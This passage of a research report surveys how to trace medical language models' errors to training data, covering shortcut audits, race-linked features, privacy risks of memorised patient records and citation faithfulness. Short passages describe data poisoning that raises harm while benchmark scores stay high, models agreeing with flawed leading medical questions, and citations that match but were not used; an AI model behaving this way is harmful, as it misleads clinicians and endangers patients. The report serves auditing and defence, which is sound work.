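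- Some records give sound advice about one drug that the model wrongly extends to another, like the paracetamol record.

A planted record may not cause an error, so the organisers should train the model several times with and without each group of planted records, and keep only the errors that are common with the group and rare without it. This check matters most when the records contain sound advice, because nobody can tell from reading them that they caused the error.

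Researchers would then apply their attribution methods to the wrong answers without knowing which records the organisers had planted. The benchmark would need several tests, since a method can pass one and fail another:

| Test | Procedure | Failure it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Find the records | Rank all records, including look-alikes that name the same drugs | The method mostly matches words |
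| Correct the answer | Remove the top records and retrain; compare with random removal and word matching | The records look relevant but made no difference |
| Find the words | Rewrite only the highlighted words and retrain; compare with rewriting other words in the same records | The highlights are readable but did not affect learning |
| Avoid new errors | Test the retrained model on other drug questions and on MedQA | The correction removed useful knowledge |
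| Help people | Ask developers and clinicians to find the fault with and without the method's results | The scores are accurate but do not help anyone |

Some questions should describe a patient without naming the dangerous interaction. The model should answer in sentences, and clinicians who do not know which records were removed should judge whether the advice is safe.

For each of 100 errors, the organisers would need six versions of the training data: one without the planted group, three for the removal test and two for the word test. Five runs per version would total 3,000. At an hour each, they would use less than a tenth of the processing time that Yu, Ghosal and Gan received for their project.

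The benchmark must test word matching. Chang and colleagues found that it was better than TrackStar at retrieving passages that state a fact, although other kinds of passage can also influence a prediction. The benchmark should therefore report separately whether a method finds records that support the wrong answer and whether it finds records that caused it. Chang and colleagues also found that support and influence became more closely aligned as models improved, so results from a small model may not hold for a larger one.

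Each invented drug should also appear in hundreds of harmless records about doses, side effects and other patients, so that its name alone does not identify the planted records. The organisers could later add real errors reported by hospitals. Nobody would know the causes of those errors in advance, so only the retraining and user tests would apply.

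## Finding misleading signals in clinical training data without influence scores

Many faults in clinical training data are patterns repeated across thousands of notes, and an auditor can look for them without scoring individual records. These patterns often lead to shortcut learning, in which a model relies on something that predicts the outcome in its training data but has little to do with the patient's condition. For example, if the ward that treats the sickest patients also uses its own note template, a model can learn to predict death from the template.

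*Spurious Correlations and Beyond* (2025) tests for a shortcut in which a model reports drug use because a note mentions alcohol or smoking. *Improving ARDS Diagnosis Through Context-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), which concerns a severe form of lung failure, found that carefully chosen measurements can also act as shortcuts when they stand in for the diagnosis label.

An auditor can search the training text for a suspect pattern, mask suspect words and retrain, or suppress suspect features inside the model.

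### Counting clinical shorthand in pretraining text

In *Diagnosing our datasets*, Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025) searched three open pretraining collections (RedPajama, Dolma and C4) and compared the results with the answers of models trained on those collections. They started with clinical shorthand, such as "HTN" for hypertension.

For each abbreviation, they counted the documents that also contained its meaning. Some of these matches are accidental, because "CA" can mean cancer or California. They therefore had GPT-4o read a sample of up to 500 documents and scaled the count accordingly:

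$$\text{estimated documents}=\frac{\text{relevant documents in the sample}}{\text{sample size}}\times\text{documents containing both terms}$$

If 10,000 documents contained both "CA" and "cancer", and 100 of 500 sampled documents used "CA" to mean cancer, the estimate would be 2,000.

Models did better on shorthand that was more common in the pretraining text. On CASI, an existing set of note excerpts with ambiguous acronyms, the rank correlation between estimated counts and accuracy was 0.56 to 0.72, depending on the model and the collection. Raw counts gave weaker correlations, from 0.44 to 0.66.

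CASI excerpts sometimes reveal the answer by spelling out the term nearby. Jia and colleagues therefore built MedLingo, a benchmark of 100 questions that give as little context as possible for shorthand from MIMIC-IV discharge notes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 96% correctly, while the models with known pretraining data scored between 38% and 71%.

Shorthand that is common in hospitals can be very rare online. Counts of the MedLingo terms in MIMIC-IV and in Dolma correlated at only 0.15, which was not statistically significant. "AVSS", for "afebrile, vital signs stable", appears 10,766 times in MIMIC-IV's discharge notes but in only about 12 Dolma documents. Every model tested except Claude failed the question about that term. A hospital could use such counts to decide which terms to test before using a model on its notes.

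The correlations do not show that a model learned anything from particular documents. If they did, a model's accuracy should correlate more strongly with term counts from its own pretraining data than with counts from other datasets, but it generally did not. OLMo trained on Dolma, yet its accuracy correlated almost as strongly with counts from C4 (0.70) as with counts from Dolma (0.72). The counts probably measure how common a term is online in general. Accuracy also varied with model size. LLaMA's accuracy on CASI rose from 44% with 7 billion parameters to 64% with 65 billion, although both versions trained on the same collection.

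Changing the training data provides better evidence. MeLLaMA, a 13-billion-parameter model further trained on medical articles and MIMIC notes, scored 84% on MedLingo, compared with 61% for its base model. But the MedLingo questions also come from MIMIC notes, so MeLLaMA's training data may have included their source passages.

### Searching for unsupported medical claims

Jia and colleagues also searched for 12 disputed or debunked claims, such as the claim that vaccines cause autism. For each one, they looked for documents with two keywords within 200 characters of each other. They then used GPT-4o to classify up to 100 of these documents as supporting the claim, opposing it or doing neither. The table gives some of the results for Dolma.

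| Disputed claim | Share in support, among documents that took a side | Estimated supporting documents |
|---|---|---|
| Magnet therapy works for arthritis | 66% | 330 |
| Fluoride causes cancer | 61% | 5,000 |
| Vaccines cause autism | 31% | 46,000 |
| Ivermectin treats COVID | 30% | 27,000 |
| Vaccines contain microchips | 4% | 330 |

The supporting documents came mainly from commercial health sites, personal blogs and news articles, and very rarely from research papers or medical encyclopedias. A developer could filter some kinds of site more strictly, but this would also remove useful training text. Patient forums, for example, supplied 61% of the sampled documents that used "Abx" for antibiotics.

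The link between these documents and what models say is weak. Across all 12 claims, a model's tendency to endorse a claim had a correlation of 0.28 with the share of supporting documents and −0.20 with their number. Correlations this small could easily arise by chance with 12 claims. However, none of the three models with open pretraining data denied the claims about fluoride or magnets, which had the highest shares of support.

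The wording of the question made a clearer difference. When Jia and colleagues asked four general models whether there was any evidence for a claim, 10% of the answers supported the claim, compared with 31% when they asked a leading question, such as how chelation therapy treats cancer. *When Helpfulness Backfires* reports that models comply with flawed medical requests even when they have the knowledge to recognise the flaw. A false answer to a leading question may therefore come from a tendency to agree with the user, and removing every web page that promotes chelation from the training data might not correct it.

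The obvious keyword search, for documents that mention both warfarin and ibuprofen, would also miss both suspected causes of the ibuprofen answer, because the forum posts never mention warfarin and the paracetamol record never mentions ibuprofen. It could still show whether warnings about the combination are rare. To find the posts, an auditor would have to guess that the problem was an omission, search for ibuprofen and knee pain, and check how many of the results mention other medicines.

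### Deliberately planted misinformation

People can also add false medical text to training data on purpose, which researchers call data poisoning. Alber and colleagues studied it in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. According to the summary in *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, small amounts of medical misinformation could make a model's output more harmful, while the model could still do well on common benchmarks.

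This is plausible because an exam such as MedQA covers many subjects. False text about one drug might change the answers to one or two questions, or none, so the total score would barely move and a hospital relying on it would see no reason to worry.

An auditor could find planted text with a corpus search only if they knew which claim to look for. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* recommends testing models with misinformation and checking their output against biomedical knowledge bases. Those checks could expose a false claim however it got into the model, but the developer would still need a search or an attribution method to find the documents responsible and remove them.

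### Masking words and retraining

*Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction* highlights words such as "tomorrow" and then tests what happens when a model trains without them. The model had to predict from clinical notes which patients would go home the day after planned spine surgery. The records covered 1,956 operations at one medical centre, and 438 patients went home the next day.

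Surgeons often write "anticipate discharge tomorrow" on the day of the operation. A model that relies on this phrase mostly repeats the surgeon's decision and learns little about who is fit to leave. The researchers had tried to prevent this by excluding notes written after a cut-off time, but the phrase can appear in earlier notes.

Their method, AuditBERT-Discharge, has four steps:

1. Fine-tune a model on the notes.
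2. Use SHAP to score how much each word in the training notes contributes to the predictions.
3. Mask the words that score highly and also appear on a prepared list of discharge terms, such as "discharge", "dc", "home" and "tomorrow".
4. Fine-tune the same starting model again on the masked notes.

The test notes stayed as they were, so any difference came from what the model had learned.

| Measure | Original notes | Masked notes |
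|---|---|---|
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Precision (higher is better) | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Recall (higher is better) | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.093 | 0.071 |

AUROC fell slightly, meaning the model was a little less likely to give a higher score to a random patient who went home the next day than to a random patient who did not. Recall fell more. Of every 100 patients who went home the next day, the model now identified 57 instead of 68. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, improved. The researchers also report better calibration, meaning the predicted probabilities were closer to how often patients went home.

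Whether this is progress depends on what the masked words meant. Some recorded legitimate planning. If a surgeon has examined the patient and expects to send them home, a bed manager would want the prediction to reflect that. The researchers acknowledge that their method does not separate such planning from information the model should not have.

They also did not mask random words for comparison, so some of the change could come from training on notes with gaps. Because the method relies on a prepared list, it can remove only words that someone already suspected. *UNMASK* (2026) addresses this limit for general text classifiers. A language model proposes surface patterns in the training data and writes each as a rule that a computer can check. The researchers then edit texts to test the suspected shortcuts.

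The hospital might not need the notes. A model using only coded data, such as procedure codes and demographics, outperformed both versions of the text model, with an AUROC of 0.95 and a Brier score of 0.042.

### Suppressing features during training

Some shortcuts are hard to capture in a word list because they involve a note's layout or several spellings of the same term. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* therefore uses latent features from a sparse autoencoder. Its method, CAST, aims to stop a model from using features that respond to formatting and other documentation artefacts. The researchers tested it on 49,832 MIMIC-IV discharge notes, predicting whether the patient would die within 30 days of leaving hospital. About 1,830 of the notes belonged to patients who did.

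To label each feature, they gave Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small language model, the ten passages that activated it most strongly. They repeated this three times and suppressed a feature only if all three runs classed it as an artefact unrelated to mortality. Typical examples were features for line breaks, list markers and the placeholders that replace patients' names. During fine-tuning, CAST subtracts what these features contribute to the model's internal state:

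$$\tilde h_t = h_t-\sum_{j\in A} r_{t,j}\,w_j$$

The model's original state at token *t* is *h*ₜ, and *A* is the set of suppressed features. The activation of feature *j* at that token is *r*ₜ,ⱼ, and *w*ⱼ is the direction the autoencoder adds to the state for that feature. The rest of the state, including whatever the autoencoder fails to rebuild, stays the same.

The researchers also tried deleting the visible artefacts from the text before ordinary fine-tuning. The table gives AUROC for two clinical models, with one type of autoencoder at two layers.

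| Model and layer | Ordinary fine-tuning | Artefacts deleted from the text | CAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClinicalBERT, layer 11 | 0.832 | 0.855 | 0.858 |
| ClinicalBERT, layer 8 | 0.825 | 0.823 | 0.843 |
| Clinical-Longformer, layer 11 | 0.867 | 0.857 | 0.874 |
| Clinical-Longformer, layer 8 | 0.856 | 0.837 | 0.852 |

CAST's largest gain, from 0.832 to 0.858, is weak evidence for CAST because deleting the artefacts achieved nearly the same result with far less work. The other three rows favour CAST more, since deletion lowered AUROC in all of them while CAST raised it in two. CAST's gains in the first three rows were statistically significant.

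That test accounts for chance in the choice of patients but not for random differences between training runs, and the researchers trained each model with only one random seed. CAST's gain also depends on the baseline. Both methods freeze the layers up to the chosen one. With only the first four layers frozen, ordinary fine-tuning of ClinicalBERT reached 0.842. Using that as the baseline would reduce CAST's largest gain from 0.026 to 0.016.

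A separate comparison gives better evidence that the choice of features matters. Suppressing artefact features improved the predictions, but suppressing the same number of mortality-related features made them worse.

No clinician checked CAST's feature labels, and three runs of one language model can agree on a label that is wrong. A label that fits ordinary text may also not fit a hospital note. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, found that a feature with the published description "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs" often responded to heart valve replacements in discharge summaries. CAST avoids this particular error by labelling features from clinical text.

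Even when a feature is labelled correctly, auditors still have to decide whether the model should use it. In CAST, one of the features that most increased the predicted risk of death represented palliative care. This feature is clinically meaningful, but like "discharge tomorrow", it partly reflects a judgement doctors had already made.

CAST is meant for models that move between hospitals with different templates, but the researchers tested it on data from only one hospital. Their second dataset, MIMIC-III, covers an earlier period at that hospital. *Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use* (2026) presents a tool that directly removes repeated and templated text from notes, but leaves for future work whether models trained on the shorter notes rely less on such artefacts.

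### Race-related features in Gemma-2

Ahsan and Wallace used features to look for a more harmful kind of association. They ran discharge summaries from Black and white patients through two Gemma-2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and searched for the features that best predicted the patient's recorded race. Only 4.3% of the notes mention race, so the search could pick up indirect associations as well as explicit mentions.

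In both models, the most predictive feature responded to "African American" and similar terms. In the smaller model, it also responded to conditions more common among Black patients, such as high blood pressure in pregnancy. More worryingly, it responded to cocaine use, gunshot wounds and incarceration.

To test whether the feature affected answers, they used steering, which meant artificially increasing the feature's activation while each model read summaries of 500 hospital stays. They then asked the models whether the patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Increasing a feature for white patients changed that share by −1 and +9 points, respectively. None of the models' written reasoning mentioned race, although most of the answers had just stated that the patient was Black.

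Steering shows that the association exists and can change an answer, but not how often this happens in normal use, because the researchers set the feature's strength themselves. So they also tested more realistic tasks, such as finding evidence of a diagnosis in a patient's notes or deciding on pain relief. The models' outputs differed when only the stated race changed. Switching off seven to nine race-related features reduced the difference slightly in two of five tasks and not at all in the other three. Instructing the models not to make assumptions based on race reduced it in four of the five, though it overcorrected in the task about cocaine.

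Ahsan and Wallace suggest that in realistic tasks, information about race may be spread across many features and mixed with clinical concepts. An auditor who finds one suspicious feature therefore cannot assume switching it off will remove the bias. The study also does not show where the association came from. The discharge summaries revealed it, but Gemma presumably learned it from other text in pretraining.

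### What an influence score would add

Influence scores add little for a shortcut such as "discharge tomorrow", which recurs across many notes, because the developer would want to mask the phrase everywhere anyway. The scores could still help confirm that the model relies on the phrase. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) proposes that if a model relies on an artefact for a prediction, the most influential training examples should contain it.

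Influence scores are better suited to finding faults in individual records, because those faults have no shared phrase to search for. Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026), in *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions*, deliberately mislabelled a fifth of the training images in one class and looked for images that made wrong predictions worse. With handwritten digits, they found almost 90% of the mislabelled images while flagging only 0.4% of the others. With chest X-rays, which are more complex, the mislabelled images also tended to have higher influence scores than the others. Clinical notes are probably closer to the X-rays in difficulty, so the detection rate for digits may not apply to them.

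Combining influence scores with highlighted words can also reveal a pattern that is missing from the input. Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, note that corpus statistics cannot show whether a model uses a pattern, and that input attribution can highlight only words in the input. They retrieved training examples for each prediction and highlighted the important words in them. In one test, the model had learned to use ratings such as "8/10" that appeared in film reviews. Input attribution alone put a number among its top five words for up to 78% of reviews, while the best combination with influence scores did so for 98%.

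However, retrieving the most similar training examples worked as well, at 99%. In a second test, where the shortcut was an overlap in wording between two sentences, similarity did much better, at 81% against 40%. The benefit came largely from looking at words in the training examples. A developer could try this with a similarity search before computing influence scores.

For the ibuprofen answer, each of the simpler audits leaves a different gap:

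| Audit | What the auditor must already suspect | What it could show | What an influence score could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus search | A claim or an omission | Few texts about ibuprofen and knee pain mention warfarin | Which texts affected this answer, possibly including the paracetamol record |
| Masking and retraining | Particular words | The wrong answer becomes rarer when "safe" is masked in records about warfarin | Which records to rewrite, so that sound advice can stay |
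| Suppressing features | A feature with a reliable label | The answer depends on a feature for reassurance about medicines | Which records strengthened that feature |

Masking and retraining can also check any suspects that a corpus search or influence scores turn up.

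## Training data that cannot be seen or shown, and citations as a substitute

To compute influence scores, an auditor needs the model's weights (another name for its parameters), software that can calculate gradients from them, and the training examples. A hospital that subscribes to a medical chatbot usually has none of these. Its options for investigating the ibuprofen answer depend on its access:

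| What the auditor has | What the auditor can do |
|---|---|
| Answers only | Reword the question, and check any citations |
| The weights | Also highlight influential words in the question, examine latent features, and score suspect texts without knowing whether the model trained on them |
| The weights and the fine-tuning data | Also search for the paracetamol record |
| The weights and all the training data | Also search for the forum posts |

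### What medical systems disclose

Most doctors see only the answers a model gives. OpenEvidence, whose maker claims that 40% of American physicians use it, and UpToDate Expert AI both search medical sources and write answers from what they find. In *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) tested both tools by entering 1,000 questions by hand in a web browser. Both scored lower than general models, but the researchers could only guess why because they did not know how the companies had built the tools.

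The companies behind general models also disclose little about their training data. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave 13 developers an average of 41 points out of 100, 17 fewer than the year before. Stricter criteria may explain part of the fall, but training data was a weak area in earlier editions too. Releasing a model's weights does not guarantee openness about its data. DeepSeek and Alibaba release their weights but scored 32 and 26.

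The October 2026 audit *What Carries Forward?* examined 41 model releases and classed 27 as open only in their weights. The other 14 came with substantial access to training code and to either the training data or information about it. The researchers chose which releases to include, so these numbers do not show how common openness is.

*MeditronFO* (2026) reports that the pretraining data are undisclosed for every major open-weight model used to build earlier medical models, including Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3. So although a hospital can download MedGemma, which Google built on Gemma 3, and calculate gradients, it cannot search the pretraining text for forum posts about sore knees. The only fully open medical models in the paper's comparison were MeditronFO's own versions of Apertus, OLMo-2 and EuroLLM.

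Restrictions on medical data can also keep a model's weights closed. *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026) explains that the code for GlobMed, a family of multilingual medical models, was published but the weights were not, because the models were trained on data with limits on use and distribution.

### Tracing answers with OLMoTrace

Fully open models allow anyone to search the training data. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, present a tool that compares an answer from an OLMo model with all 4.6 trillion tokens of its training text in about 4.5 seconds. It works in four steps:

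1. Find the longest word sequences in the answer that also appear, word for word, in the training data.
2. Keep the longest and most unusual of these, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer.
3. Retrieve up to ten training documents for each sequence.
4. Rank the documents by the words they share with the question and answer.

The tool is fast because its index sorts every position in the training text alphabetically by the words that follow, so it can look up a phrase much as a reader looks up a word in a dictionary.

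Liu and colleagues warn that the matching documents are neither causes of the answer nor evidence for it. The phrase "a short course is safe" in the ibuprofen answer might match a page about steroids that had no effect on the answer. The tool would also miss the paracetamol record unless the answer repeated the record's wording.

A small change to a text can easily hide its source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested whether tracing methods could find the original code after its variables were renamed. On passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace did much worse than a competing method because every new name interrupted the match. Replacing "paracetamol" with "ibuprofen" in a sentence would also interrupt the match.

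Full openness is still valuable because independent auditors can repeat one another's searches and compute influence scores for a shortlist of documents. But training is hard to reproduce exactly, so they may be unable to confirm that the published data produced the published weights. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) warns that part of an audit could therefore concern data the developer never used. It concludes that publishing weights and data can help attackers, and that users still have to trust the developer. That trust matters most if a developer has something to hide. For an honest mistake such as the ibuprofen answer, the published data are probably a reasonable place to start.

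A company can also run OLMoTrace privately, since the tool works for any model whose operator has the full training data. The company could then report the matches to a hospital without publishing the data.

### A hospital's own records and a vendor's pretraining data

A hospital that fine-tunes an open-weight model has everything it needs to trace answers to its own records. It should first run the same question through the model from before fine-tuning. If that version also gives the answer that ibuprofen is safe, the hospital's records did not introduce the error. If only the fine-tuned version does, the hospital has good reason to compute influence scores for its records, although fine-tuning may also have brought out an association learned in pretraining.

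Some hospitals fine-tune a model through a vendor's online service, so they have the fine-tuning records but not the model's weights. Without the weights they cannot compute influence scores, but they can search for records that may have caused an answer and pay for another fine-tuning run that leaves those records out. This would test the paracetamol record directly, but only if someone already suspected it.

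The vendor keeps the pretraining data, so a contract that requires a search of the data after a serious error should also let an independent auditor do the search. *Dissolution of Continuity of Ethical Governance in Data Science Health Research* recommends audit rights for a related case, where companies train commercial models on clinical data. It warns that patients and hospitals may have little remedy if the contract does not cover audits, deletion and model updates.

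### When the source is another patient's record

If a developer trained the model on hospital notes, the most influential example may be another patient's record. Showing it to the warfarin patient's doctor would reveal the other patient's medical history for a purpose unrelated to that patient's care.

Models can also reveal records without an attribution tool. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine Prevalence Characteristics and Implications*, used over 13,000 inpatient records from Yale New Haven Health, about 10,000 of them to fine-tune models for diagnosis. They then gave each model the opening of a training record and checked whether it reproduced at least 30 consecutive tokens of the rest.

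The two fine-tuned models did so in 2% to 5% of cases when given openings of 50 tokens, and in 28% to 31% when given 500. Without this fine-tuning, the same models did so in 7% to 9% of cases with 500 tokens, so some of the matches probably reflect standard phrases. One fine-tuned model also reproduced 3,192 identifying details across 10,000 outputs, including 2,212 dates or ages and 901 names. Some of the names may be doctors', since the published example is a doctor's signature on a report.

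The study's best-known figure, that up to 87% of memorised content survives fine-tuning, comes from tests of Meditron-7B, not from the Yale records. The developers of this medical model had continued its pretraining on texts that included public clinical guidelines. Li and colleagues compared the guideline passages it reproduced before and after fine-tuning. Of the passages that either version reproduced, both reproduced 87% with 500-token prompts and 72% with 50-token prompts. Memorising guidelines is useful, but the result suggests that developers should not count on fine-tuning to erase patient notes.

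Someone trying to learn a patient's private information would rarely have the opening of the patient's record. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) therefore tested what someone could extract from a model using only a few facts about the patient. They continued pretraining Qwen3.5-9B on 378,035 notes from 26,948 family-practice patients, without removing names or dates. They then gave the model these facts and had it write a clinical note.

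When given general facts about a patient, such as age, occupation and number of children, the model identified sensitive diagnoses no better than chance. When given details that might appear on an appointment reminder (name, date of birth, date of the last visit, doctor and practice), it reached an AUROC of 0.91 for abortion and 0.82 for HIV, where 0.5 is chance. For similar patients whose notes were not in the training data, the AUROC was 0.29 lower for abortion and 0.32 lower for HIV. Most of the model's success therefore came from training on the patients' notes.

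These figures do not estimate the risk from a typical medical chatbot. All the patients in the training data had at least one sensitive diagnosis. The AUROC covers only the generated notes that mentioned the diagnosis being tested. For abortion and HIV, that was about a third of the notes on average across all the tests. The model also lacked the further training that turns a language model into a chatbot, and that training might suppress such output or make it easier to request.

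Much of the copied text was harmless. When the model received the appointment details, 36% of the memorised tokens were template text, such as "Negative for chest pain, shortness of breath". Ronaghi and colleagues searched for the source of each memorised passage and found 45% in more than one patient's notes and 4.9% in the notes of over 8,000 patients. If auditors showed one patient's record as the source of such a phrase, they would expose that patient without explaining the model's output. Auditors should therefore filter out template text before they open individual records.

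### Ways to show less

The simplest protection is to let only auditors see the records. Ronaghi and colleagues kept all clinical text in a secure computing environment, used an AI judge approved for health information, and published only invented examples. An attribution audit could work the same way, but the doctor, the patient and the public would have to trust the auditor's conclusion. A second auditor with the same access could repeat the analysis. The ethics board waived patient consent for Ronaghi and colleagues' research, but that waiver would not automatically cover routine audits.

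A summary can be shared with more people. An auditor might report that several hundred influential posts recommend ibuprofen for knee pain and that none mentions other medicines. Summaries work well for a large group of texts that share a fault but less well for a single record, because the fault may lie in the exact wording, and a summary detailed enough to explain it could identify the patient.

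An auditor could instead invent a record with the same suspected fault and compute its influence score. If it scores about as high as the original, it is a reasonable stand-in to show the doctor. If it scores much lower, the rewriting has probably removed something that contributed to the original's score.

De-identifying the records, as the MIMIC team did, reduces the risk but misses some details. In a sample of 200 outputs from the Yale study, reviewers found 30 identifying details that the automatic tool had overlooked, though 23 of them were the patient's sex, which identifies nobody by itself. The sample also contained 98 other sensitive details, such as substance use and family relationships, which are more worrying but fall outside the standard definition of an identifier. Removing all of these details would protect patients better, but could also remove the medical context that explains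 why a record affected an answer.

Li and colleagues also mention differential privacy, which limits how much any single record can change the model during training. It would therefore also limit the influence that attribution could find for any one record. A fault shared by hundreds of records could still affect the model, so auditors would have to look for groups of records.

### How retrieval supplies citations

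Citations avoid most of these problems because they usually lead to published documents. A doctor can read a cited guideline without access to the model's weights or training data, and the guideline contains no patient's history. Citations are therefore the practical substitute for training-data attribution in most medical tools.

Tools usually produce citations through retrieval-augmented generation. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes the most common setup. The system splits guidelines, papers and other documents into passages, and turns each passage and the question into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. It selects the passages whose numbers are most similar to the question's. The model receives these passages with the question and writes an answer, often with a marker after each statement that links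 to a passage. Developers can add a new guideline to the collection without retraining the model.

Some doctors interviewed for *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care* said that checking an answer's references reassured them about its quality. Whether they should be reassured depends on three questions that *When fluency outpaces provenance* distinguishes: does the source exist, does it support the specific claim, and is it adequate for the decision at hand?

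### Whether the sources support the answers

Retrieval has largely solved the problem of invented sources. *Reference Quality of OpenEvidence across Five Medical Specialties* (Lotan, Omar and colleagues, 2026) checked 4,979 citations from OpenEvidence and confirmed none as fabricated, but did not check whether the sources supported the answers. A review of 11 studies, *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, also found no fabricated citations, but found errors of interpretation in answers with accurate citations.

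Citing sources that support the answer is a harder standard to meet. *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduced SourceCheckup, which splits an answer into statements and checks each one against the cited sources. In tests of seven models on 800 medical questions, 50% to 90% of answers were not fully supported, depending on the model. Even for GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support.

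Those models are now old, but newer tests still find large gaps. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) examined 3,474 of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with search results, on medical questions. An automatic checker judged that the cited pages supported only 47.1% of the statements it could score. Of all statements, 20.8% made factual claims with no citation.

In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), models answered unsolved biomedical research questions. For every model except GLM-5.1, nearly all the cited papers existed. Among citations to real papers, the share that fully supported the claim was 41.2% for DeepSeek-V4, 29.8% for Qwen3.6 and 4.1% for GLM-5.1. The language models that judged the citations read only titles and abstracts, so they may have missed support elsewhere in the papers. The questions were also harder than most a doctor would ask.

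A system can make its answers easier to check by quoting the exact passage. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave fourteen models sections from four guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, along with 222 questions answerable from those guidelines. The models had to attach a word-for-word quotation to every clinical claim. A language model judged whether the quotations supported every part of each claim. The researchers also searched the same sections for better quotations. The table shows percentages of all claims for four of the models.

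| Model | Has an exact quotation | Fully supported by its quotations | Fully supported after the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1 | 78.3 | 92.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3 | 75.6 | 92.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0 | 37.1 | 85.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5 | 24.9 | 38.6 |

Nearly all of Claude Opus 5's quotations supported at least part of the claim, and the guidelines often contained the rest, so its low figure does not mean that most of its claims were wrong. For example, a model might write that a patient on warfarin should avoid ibuprofen because both drugs raise the risk of bleeding, but quote only the advice to avoid it. The doctor would still have to look up the reason. A developer could fix many such cases by adding the search for better quotations to the system.

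A tool with good citations can still give worse answers than a general model. In the comparison by Vishwanath and colleagues, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI averaged 74.8% on HealthBench, a set of health questions with grading criteria from physicians, while three general models averaged 91.7%. These scores call for some caution because an OpenAI model did the grading and another OpenAI model came first. The tools may have improved since. The researchers suggest that retrieval can lower accuracy if the system finds the wrong material or the model uses it badly.

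### What a correct citation leaves unexplained

A model might draw on its training to state that warfarin and ibuprofen interact, then cite a retrieved guideline that happens to agree. Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, call such a citation correct but unfaithful.

Researchers examined the internal state of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to find what determines whether it cites a document. The model answered simple factual questions twice, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant one. The researchers then copied parts of the model's internal state from one run into the other. For a question about the capital of Uganda, copying the state at the word "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or remove the citation, although the question was the same in both runs. The state at the answer mattered less.

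This suggests that the model cites partly because a name in the document matches a name in the question. When Van Dort and Heuss strengthened by 20% the parts of the model that favour citing, over 90% of missing citations were restored, with almost no effect on whether the answers were correct. If medical models work the same way, a model might cite a document because it mentions warfarin and ibuprofen, whether or not the model used the document's advice. The evidence comes from one small model and single-fact questions, so larger models may behave differently.

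A developer can test a citation without looking inside the model. The simplest way is to reverse the advice in the cited passage and ask the question again. If the answer changes to match, the model was using the passage. If the answer stays the same, the model may have relied on another passage or on what it learned in training.

Retrieval makes some errors much easier to trace and correct. If the ibuprofen answer came from an outdated leaflet in the document collection, a log of the retrieved passages would show it, and the developer could remove the leaflet the same day. But if the model received a clear warning about the combination and still called it safe, the log would show only that the warning was retrieved. To find out why the warning had no effect, someone would again need the weights and training data.

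## From a highlighted token set to accountability for care

Suppose a patient on warfarin takes ibuprofen for a week on a medical language model's advice and is hospitalized with a bleeding stomach ulcer. The company that fine-tuned the model runs an attribution method on its own data. The method highlights two words, "warfarin" and "safe", in a record where a doctor approves paracetamol. The patient wants to know who is responsible, but those two words are not enough to determine that.

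### The parts of accountability

Accountability for care requires an identifiable party to answer for the harm, give reasons that other people can check, have the power to correct the fault, and compensate the patient or otherwise put things right. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Medicine* holds vendors accountable for the claims they make about their systems and physicians accountable for how they use those systems in care. It also calls for redress after adverse events, independent audits of the root cause, and protection for people who report concerns.

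One party rarely covers all four parts. A hospital can apologise and pay for an error that only the developer can correct, and a developer can retrain the model without telling the patient anything. Technical work on auditing tends to focus on correction. *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction*, for example, defines an audit purely as a technical procedure in which nobody has to answer for the model.

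### Reviewing the warfarin incident

The review team first asks the same version of the model the saved question 100 times, because a model picks its tokens partly at random. If 80 of the answers call ibuprofen safe, the error is repeatable, and it makes sense to look for a cause.

A high score does not show that the error depended on the paracetamol record, so the company retrains the model several times without it and asks the same question again. If only 20% of answers are now wrong, the record made a large difference. If 75% are still wrong, something else is producing the error, perhaps a second record with the same pattern. In that case, neither record would be necessary for the error, although together they caused it.

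A pharmacist who reads the whole paracetamol record will find nothing wrong with it. The problem may be that the training data has no record of a doctor warning a warfarin patient against ibuprofen. Attribution methods score only texts in the training set, so they cannot highlight a missing warning.

The highlights also don't show who included the record, so the company needs a log of where the record came from, who approved it and when. A clinician who approved it was right to do so. The people who decided what the data should cover and which tests the model had to pass probably bear more responsibility.

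Deleting the record might not protect the next patient. The company should compare a model trained without the record to one trained with it and some added warnings about ibuprofen, by asking both models about ibuprofen and paracetamol. The test should include paracetamol because a model that advises every warfarin patient against it would replace one error with another.

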